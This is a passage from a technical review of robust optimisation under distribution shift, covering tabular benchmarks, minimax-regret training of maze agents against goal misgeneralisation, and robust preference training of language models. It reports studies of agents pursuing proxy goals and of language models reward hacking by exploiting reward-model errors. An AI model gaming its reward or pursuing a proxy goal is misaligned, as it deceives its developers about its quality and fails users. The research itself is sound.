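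With $R^2$ values this low, a developer cannot reliably choose a model by its accuracy on the source data. For accidents, a configuration's accuracy in California predicted almost nothing about its accuracy in Oregon. By contrast, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, which would justify choosing that way.

Other tabular evidence is more reassuring. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 tasks and 19 types of model, source accuracy and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy. The two results may be compatible, since large differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a close fit across tasks even if the ranking of models within one task is unreliable.

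### DRO against ordinary training and tree ensembles

Liu and colleagues used small neural networks to test CVaR and $\chi^2$ training, the trimmed versions of both, and group DRO with groups defined by sex or hour of the day. On the target data, these methods were competitive in three of the seven cases (moving house, taxi rides and older Californians) and did worse than other methods in the remaining four. Their results also varied widely with the settings.

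Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are a standard choice for tabular data, were competitive in six of the seven cases. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other models from source to target, so their advantage in the target probably comes from fitting the source better.

This comparison is not quite fair to DRO, because the tree ensembles and the robust networks differ in model type as well as objective. Liu and colleagues addressed this in an August 2025 revision, which expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. They found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model type and tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

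In the original study, DRO and the tree ensembles both improved notably when their settings were chosen using a small set of labelled data from the target. As with Colored MNIST, the methods had lacked information about the shift.

Causal relations should hold everywhere, but *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that methods that look for them did not improve predictions on any of the many tabular datasets it examined. The paper concludes that the assumptions behind the causal theory are unlikely to hold in such data.

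### A missing column

The move from California to Puerto Rico shows how a concept shift can arise. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place and used a small decision tree to find the people the two models disagreed about most. These were mainly college-educated workers in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, but the dataset did not record how well anyone spoke English. The original census survey did, and adding that column reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

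If $c$ is the missing variable, the relation that the model learns is an average over its values:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x).$$

The left-hand side can change between places even if $p(y\mid x,c)$ is the same everywhere. Suppose 80% of managers who speak fluent English have a high income, compared with 40% of those who don't. If 90% of managers are fluent in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, then 76% have a high income in California and 48% in Puerto Rico. A model without the column predicts a high income for every manager and is wrong for 24% in California and 52% in Puerto Rico. With the column, it can predict a high income only for fluent speakers, and the error rates fall to 22% and 36%.

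Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota. They also tried adding 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data, which helped more when the records came from the affected group than from the whole population. Both remedies relied on labelled data from the target, so neither was available before the model was used there.

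### When the set leaves out the shift

In the managers example, an adversary that reweights the California data could reproduce Puerto Rico's relation between being a manager and having a high income, because California has managers with and without high incomes. It would have to multiply the weight of managers without high incomes by about 2.2, which CVaR allows if $\alpha$ is below about 0.46. But the same ambiguity set allows equally large changes for every other occupation, in either direction, and the model has to be trained against all of them.

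Group DRO uses a smaller uncertainty set, which may not contain the test distribution. If 78% of male and 72% of female managers in California have a high income, every mixture of the two groups has a rate between those figures. The rate in Puerto Rico is 48%, outside that range, so the worst-group loss in California does not bound the loss in Puerto Rico.

A divergence ball of any size contains only reweightings of the training distribution. If the target includes cases that never occurred in training, it lies outside the ball, and the guarantee gives no information about it.

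Including the right distribution in the set does not always help much either. Suppose the designer knows both relations but lacks the language column, and the set contains California's managers and Puerto Rico's. Predicting a high income gives errors of 24% in California and 52% in Puerto Rico, and predicting a low income gives 76% and 48%. Tossing a coin gives the lowest worst-case error, 50% in both places. Adding the language column gave a lower error in both places than any objective could without it.

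### Building the set from past shifts

Defenders of DRO can correctly reply that these failures come from the choice of ambiguity set rather than the minimax rule, since the rule's guarantee covers only distributions in the set. Kuhn and colleagues describe an ambiguity set as a family of distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information, and a ball of arbitrary radius around one state's data uses hardly any of that information. But the rule is then only as useful as the evidence for the set, and Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that DRO needs more refined sets.

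A designer can set the radius from the size of earlier shifts, for example by measuring the distance from the training state to $K$ other states and using the largest. If the next state is effectively a random draw from the same population as those $K$, the chance that it lies further away than all of them is at most $1/(K+1)$, which is 10% with nine measured states and 2% with 49. The calculation fails if the next shift is of a new kind. A ball that reaches the furthest state also contains many distributions that resemble no state.

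Several proposals try to exclude absurd distributions from the set over which the worst case is taken. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) draws one transport ball around the training data and another around auxiliary data from a related source, and keeps only the distributions that lie in both. This makes the solution less cautious, but both radii have to be large enough for the overlap to contain the test distribution. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) starts from mixtures of observed environments, such as hospitals or regions, and allows for further shifts within each one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of generative model, to keep the distributions in the set consistent with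 the training data. That should exclude absurd distributions, but it helps little if the relation between inputs and outcomes in the target data is new.

### Predicting which customers will leave

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a commentary for information systems researchers, recommends DRO for practical use. Its main example is a US online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would buy nothing more within a year. The company trained its model on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. It had never before offered a discount above 20%. The model performed worse on customers from late 2013 and early 2014.

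AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who leaves above one who stays, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a tree ensemble. Both the customers and the relation between their characteristics and whether they left had changed. Before the promotion, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to.

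The commentary argues for DRO here partly because the company could not simply retrain on recent customers, since it takes a year to learn whether they have left. It adds that an ambiguity set can include both covariate and concept shift, while most methods for unseen domains assume that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. It also argues that researchers should consider losses under bad conditions, as portfolio managers do, and compares the weaker performance in ordinary conditions to an insurance premium. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI agents that place orders or route vehicles. It proposes stress tests against worst-case distributions because rare failures can dominate the total cost, but it is conceptual and does not test the idea on measured shifts.

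The commentary's version of DRO uses disagreements between past domains to shape the set. For a training example $z_i$ from one domain, the adversary roughly solves

$$\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma_1\,c(z,z_i)-\gamma_2\,\ell(\theta';z)\big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of altering the example and $\theta'$ is a model trained on another domain. The adversary therefore looks for an altered customer whom the current model gets wrong, who still resembles a real one, and whom the other domain's model gets right. To choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the designer leaves out one past domain at a time and checks performance on it.

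On customers from after the promotion, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.659 for ERM and 0.670 for group DRO. In a second test, on deaths in intensive care across four US regions, it reached 0.914, compared with 0.852 for ERM and 0.868 for group DRO. According to the commentary, the gain was larger in the second test because hospital data mainly show covariate shift.

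These results are better for DRO than those of Liu and colleagues, but they come from only two datasets and a method that the commentary introduces. More than half of the loss caused by the promotion remained. The guarantee probably did not apply, because no earlier period contained a similar promotion from which to learn how customers would respond. The commentary acknowledges that a DRO model may deteriorate like an ERM model when a shift exceeds the range seen in the training domains.

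It therefore also recommends simulating shifts of increasing severity and plotting performance against their size, to find where the model breaks down. To measure the size, it suggests training a simple classifier to tell the original data from the shifted data. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two datasets is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. A classifier given only the customers' features would miss a pure reversal in the effect of discounts, so for concept shift it needs the outcomes as well.

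## A maze agent trained on the worst levels

The online retailer could learn how customers respond to a large promotion only after running one. But when an agent learns in a simulator, the program that generates its ordinary training situations can generate rare ones too. The designer still has to decide which situations to train on, and a poor choice can produce an agent that is skilful but pursues the wrong goal.

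Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse that receives a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner earns almost as much reward in training as one that looks for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that always runs to the corner still finds its way around the walls, but it ends up in an empty corner.

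This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" describes only behaviour here, since the mouse acts as if it were rewarded for reaching the corner. The corner is a misleading clue like the background in Waterbirds, but the mistake affects a whole course of action instead of a single prediction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that making such an agent more capable could worsen the outcome, because the extra skill would serve the wrong goal.

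### Levels that tell two goals apart

A level $\theta$ is one complete setting of the environment, which here means the walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state of each level. Its expected return under a reward function $R$ is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. With $\gamma=0.999$, a mouse that reaches the cheese in 50 steps has a return of about 0.95.

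The true goal gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, while the proxy goal gives the same reward for reaching the corner. Nobody trains the mouse on the proxy goal, and the designer may never have thought of it.

When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so training on these ordinary levels gives no evidence against the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. However, if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy has a true return of zero, so the level gives no evidence either way.

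The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and most harmful when $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Three objectives

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution $\Lambda$ of levels:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V^R(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

Maximin return maximises the return in the worst level:

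$$\max_\pi\ \min_\theta\ V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret, which earlier served to compare predictors on noisy sources, minimises the largest shortfall from the best policy for the level:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes the same three approaches in terms of the payoff to the adversary that chooses the levels. This payoff is a constant for ordinary training on random levels, the negative of the agent's return for maximin training, and the agent's regret for minimax regret training.

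Suppose a training set contains three kinds of maze, and ignore discounting.

| Cheese | Share of training | Return, cheese-seeking mouse | Return, corner-seeking mouse | Regret, corner-seeking mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 98% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, reachable | 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Behind walls | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average returns are 0.99 for the cheese-seeking mouse and 0.98 for the corner-seeking one, a difference that training can easily miss. The lowest returns are both 0, so maximin return cannot distinguish the two. The highest regrets are 0 and 1 respectively, the largest difference possible.

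### What each objective permits

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover every policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of it. Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but in deployment it is optimal for the proxy goal and its true return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

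The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in use. The theorem proves that such a policy is near-optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

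The second theorem says that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in use. Write $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the policy's average regret over a distribution of levels. Then

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})\;\le\;\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_\Lambda G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the distribution the policy meets in use is one the adversary could pick. The last step holds because the policy can observe the level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The share $\alpha$ does not appear in the bound. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

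Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever method was used to train it.

Let $v$ be the best return that any policy can achieve in the least rewarding level. Under maximin return, every policy that earns at least $v$ in every level is optimal. If the cheese in one maze is walled off, $v$ is zero and every policy is optimal, including one that makes the mouse stand still. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that some maximin policy earns, in each level met in use, only the lowest achievable return that is at least $v$.

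The weakness comes from the unsolvable mazes, not from optimising the minimum return. Episodes last at most 128 steps, so an optimal mouse has a return of at least 0.88 in any maze it can solve. If the designer could remove every unsolvable maze, a corner-seeking mouse would no longer be maximin-optimal, because it gets zero return in most distinguishing levels. Regret makes this filtering unnecessary. It subtracts a policy's return from the best achievable return, so every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, just as subtraction removed the noisy laboratory's unavoidable error.

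### What the guarantee assumes

The adversary can only choose levels the simulator can produce. If every level available before deployment has the cheese in the corner, minimax regret is no better than ordinary training.

The reward must also be right in the rare levels. A designer who checked the reward only in typical mazes might have programmed it for the corner by mistake, and an adversary that maximises regret under that reward would train the mouse more thoroughly to go there. (Guarding against errors in the reward calls for a worst case over reward functions, which researchers have tried with language models.)

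Finally, the agent has to observe the level. When it can't, two levels may look identical and require different actions, so that no policy is optimal in both. The regret that remains even under the best possible policy is called irreducible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound then grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where

$$g=\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_\pi G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}).$$

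The gap $g$ is large when the worst levels have a lot of irreducible regret and the levels met in use have little.

### Three grid worlds

Methods that let an adversary choose the training levels are called unsupervised environment design. Dennis and colleagues proposed the regret-based form in 2020. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomisation, which draws every training level at random from a fixed distribution.

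Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new random levels, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. In others it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has just trained on and considers adding the edited levels to the store. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

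Both methods need an estimate of regret. The simpler estimator subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return that any training run has achieved in the level. The other, an oracle, uses a path-finding algorithm to compute the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only because the mazes are small and fully known.

The agents trained in three worlds, each 13 by 13 cells. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, which uses up a key. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomisation began to generalise correctly.

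| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. When this share was below the thresholds in the table, domain randomisation produced capable agents with the wrong goal. They still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they earned little true reward while often reaching the corner or the dish, or collecting more keys than they could use.

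Regret-based training usually lowered the threshold. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods generalised correctly at 1% with either estimator, and some combinations of method and estimator did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. PLR with the simpler estimator was the least robust of the regret-based combinations.

Domain randomisation runs 256 mazes in parallel and draws new ones each round, so it covers about 1.6 million mazes in 200 million training steps. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of those are distinguishing. A regret-based method can store the few it finds and train on them repeatedly, and ACCEL can also make thousands of variants of each.

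Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Each training step took about twice as long with the regret-based methods, because they also have to evaluate levels for the store, but they still needed far less time overall.

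The thresholds probably don't carry over to other settings. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once. When the input gave each position once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small shares. A designer who doesn't know how prominent the proxy is can't work out a safe share in advance.

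In theory, minimax regret training succeeds whatever the share of distinguishing levels, but every method in the main experiments eventually failed as that share fell. PLR cannot replay a maze it has never drawn, and ACCEL's restricted edits cannot create a new kind of maze. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the underlying distribution. This result strongly supports the theory, but choosing to allow those edits requires a designer to realise that the position of the cheese might change.

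Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents in one maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in certain positions.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL with the simpler estimator did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests, the only world where that estimator did not make distinguishing levels more common in training.

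The likely cause is that chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return is close to 3, the agent averages 1, and its best run so far opened two chests. The true regret is about 2, but the estimate is only 1. An ordinary level with ten chests gives the agent more chances of a lucky run, so the regret estimate for that level is closer to the true value, and the level can replace the distinguishing one in the store. ACCEL then worsens the error by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels.

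ACCEL succeeded in the same world when it used the oracle. But for each level, the oracle had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, using complete knowledge of the maze. Nobody has such an oracle for a complex environment, so the results with the simpler estimator are the better guide to current practice.

### Training on mazes with no solution

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran PLR and two versions of ACCEL with a maximin adversary, which scores levels by the negative of the agent's return instead of by estimated regret. The adversaries quickly filled their stores with levels on which the agent received no reward.

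For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The unsolvable share of the store fell to around 50% as distinguishing levels became more common. Cheese in the corner is easier to wall off than cheese in the open, and only about 7% of random distinguishing levels are unsolvable.

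The trained agents failed on distinguishing levels and did badly even on ordinary ones. This is worse than goal misgeneralisation, since the agents did not learn to do anything well. The outcome is consistent with the maximin theorem but does not follow from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the main problem was a lack of training signal, because an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from, whether the maze is impossible or just too hard for it at that stage.

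Maximin return is also the usual objective for robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the designer knows only a set of possible transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that tractable methods usually assume rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst transitions in each state independently. Suppose the wind blows either east or west all day. An east wind costs a mouse ten steps in one corridor, and a west wind costs it ten in another. A mouse that uses both corridors loses ten steps on any real day, but a rectangular set allows a loss of twenty because the adversary can choose a different wind for each corridor. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes non-rectangular sets as narrower and less conservative, but they are much harder to use.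 Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the recursive equations behind the standard algorithms no longer apply. One compromise lets the transitions depart from the designer's best estimate at most $k$ times in a run. This problem remains solvable if the agent knows how many departures have occurred, but an agent that sees only the states may be unable to count them. The adversary in the cheese experiments picks whole mazes, so it cannot combine transitions from different mazes.

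### T-mazes and stalled training

Minimax regret can also fail when the agent cannot observe the whole level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching it earns 1, and going the wrong way earns −1. The adversary can also choose from many ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

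The agent can do no better than guess in the T-mazes, which gives an average return of 0. A policy with the maze's identity as an input would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and nothing can reduce it. In an ordinary maze the regret is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never reaches the goal. An adversary that maximises regret therefore picks each of the two T-mazes half the time and never picks an ordinary maze.

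Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, so training is complete by the minimax criterion, but the agent may not be able to solve any ordinary maze. The bound for agents that cannot observe the level does not rule this out. If only ordinary mazes occur in use, the gap $g$ is $1-0=1$, but no agent can lose more than 0.9 on those mazes anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

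Regret excludes errors that even a policy designed for a single level could not avoid there, like those on the unintelligible street recordings, but it still includes errors that arise because one policy has to serve two levels it cannot tell apart.

### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is to keep the minimax regret solution and continue training wherever it leaves room for improvement. The procedure repeats three steps:

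1. Find a policy and an adversary that are in equilibrium, so that neither can do better by changing alone.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the levels this adversary uses.
3. Remove those levels, and solve the game again on the rest while changing only behaviour that is not yet fixed.

The procedure ends when every level has appeared in some round. In the example, the agent learns to guess in the T-mazes during the first round. The second round excludes them, so the adversary has to pick ordinary mazes. These look different from the T-mazes from the start, so the agent is free to learn how to solve them.

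Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the regret achieved on earlier levels and that the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises. The final policy therefore still has the lowest possible worst-case regret across all levels. But it may not be the best possible policy for the later levels. If one of them looks like a T-maze for the first few steps, the agent has to begin with the behaviour it learned in T-mazes.

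Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this by training on several stores of levels, for a fixed amount each. It rejects a level if the agent's whole run there could also have occurred in a level from an earlier store. A single network learns throughout, but updates only on the parts of a run that distinguish the level from earlier ones.

In the maze experiment, PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi went on to train on other levels and solved more of the test mazes. In a second experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent, and PLR trained almost entirely on levels where the agent was blindfolded. It still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi, so training on levels with irreducible regret does not always prevent useful learning.

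The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it has to guess, and the rewards are ten times as large. Random guessing then has an average return of about −9.7 against a best possible 10, a regret of 19.7. When the answer is visible, the regret cannot exceed 2. PLR therefore hardly ever trained on levels with a visible answer and failed on them, while ReMiDi chose the right lever in those levels every time. When the answer was hidden, both were right about once in 64 attempts, so they had the same worst-case regret.

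The last experiment used simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. In others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | PLR, highest regret | PLR, lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
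| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues deliberately built all these environments to contain irreducible regret. They say such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates, which the Keys and Chests agents needed, could therefore make stagnation more common.

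ReMiDi also requires knowing which runs are possible in which levels. This could be computed exactly in the experiments, but a designer with a complex simulator usually can't do so. ReMiDi's guarantee, like the other guarantees for this kind of training, holds only if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that they will.

### Other ways to score a level

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) rewrites minimax regret as an expected regret over a list of levels, each with its own probability. This gives the problem the same form as group DRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to this work as a possible route to methods that converge more reliably. The paper also warns that levels with high regret may not be the ones from which an agent learns efficiently.

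Sampling for Learnability, a method from 2024, therefore replaces regret with the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. This excludes unsolvable mazes, but it would not help with either of the problems above. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so a level with nothing left to learn gets the highest possible score. A corner-seeking mouse almost never finds cheese elsewhere, so the levels that could correct it would score close to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied this method's effect on goal misgeneralisation.

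Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the objective and try to estimate it better. They argue that the two most common estimates both favour levels the agent already solves fairly often. One, like the simpler estimator in the cheese experiments, relies on the agent having achieved a high return in the level at least once. The other is high when the agent does better than expected, although the agent usually does worse than expected on hard levels.

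Their alternative uses the agent's value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. In a deterministic level with accurate predictions,

$$\text{Regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\Big[\gamma^t V(s_t)+\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k\Big]-V(s_0).$$

Suppose the predicted return is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.7 when the agent nears a key, and falls again as it wanders away. Ignoring discounting, a better policy could have gone to the key and earned at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.4. The estimate detects this regret even if the agent has never reached the goal. In practice, Mead and colleagues average a smoothed version of the estimate over the whole run.

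They combine this with a generator that builds the level piece by piece as the agent explores it, so that the generator gets feedback on each piece. Their motivating example is a maze with a locked door. The agent can ignore the door in most random mazes, and only a few require the agent to fetch the key first. As mazes grow, random sampling is less likely to produce these hard cases. Mead and colleagues report that their estimate outperformed existing ones and that the combined method consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

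The new estimate can give unsolvable levels a high score if the value function is too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. But if the mouse always runs to the corner, it may never have solved a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and the rule would then discard the levels it most needs to train on.

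## Language models trained on uncertain human preferences

The programmer of a maze can write down the reward for reaching the cheese in one line. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer to a question, so developers of language models estimate one from people's choices. Raters see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a reward function $r$ determines how often they pick the first:

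$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the first answer's reward is higher by 2, raters pick it about 88% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a network called a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model they started with. A simpler use of the reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest score.

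Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model $\pi$ on the comparisons themselves and replaces the difference in rewards with the margin

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A margin of zero means that the trained model favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ exactly as much as the reference model did.

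Distribution shift has two sources. First, developers collect comparisons under controlled conditions, while the preferences of real users vary with location and demographics, as Sahu and Wells (2026) point out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. The prompts change too. Second, training itself moves the language model towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

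In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this second shift. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models that started from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model against one reward model increased the disagreement further. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this disagreement because the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data.

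A language model can therefore raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as optimising a misspecified stand-in for what people want. The language model typically ends up giving repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but people judge poorly.

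### An adversary that changes the votes

A DRO version of DPO could let the adversary reweight prompts, answers and votes together. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes training too cautious, because the adversary can emphasise prompts and answers that rarely occur. Developers control how they collect prompts and answers, but human votes stay noisy no matter how many the developers collect. The paper's method therefore lets the adversary change only the votes.

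Suppose a fraction $q$ of raters prefer the first answer. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

which is a $\chi^2$ ball for a vote with two outcomes. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case lies at one end of the permitted interval. For each pair, the program computes the DPO loss for either verdict and moves $p$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ towards the verdict with the higher loss, stopping at 0 or 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step with this $p$ in place of $q$, so the extra computation is negligible.

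With $\rho=0.1$ and 80% of raters in favour, the adversary can lower that share to about 67%. The best margin then falls from 1.39 to 0.72, so the model learns the same preference less strongly. With 60% in favour, the adversary can move the share anywhere from about 45% to 75%. This range includes an even split, so the best margin is zero, as it is for every pair with between 35% and 65% in favour. On these contested pairs, the cautious choice is to keep the reference model's preference, whichever response it favours.

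The interval shrinks to a point when $q$ is 0 or 1, so with only one vote per pair the method is identical to plain DPO unless the designer first softens the labels. Otherwise, it needs several votes per pair, or probabilities from a reward model or an AI judge.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3-mini, on the roughly 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback. They added noise by mixing each vote share with its opposite. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer, as judged by a reward model or the language model GPT-4o-mini. DrDPO is an earlier robust version of DPO.

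| Judge and share flipped | DPO | DrDPO | New method, $\rho=0.008$ | New method, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, none | 29.80 | 29.40 | 32.56 | 27.20 |
| Reward model, 30% | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.76 | 27.04 |
| Reward model, 60% | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02 | 24.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 43.77 | 44.85 | 43.24 | 40.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 30% | 36.19 | 38.84 | 35.17 | 33.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 60% | 26.97 | 25.51 | 28.75 | 27.97 |

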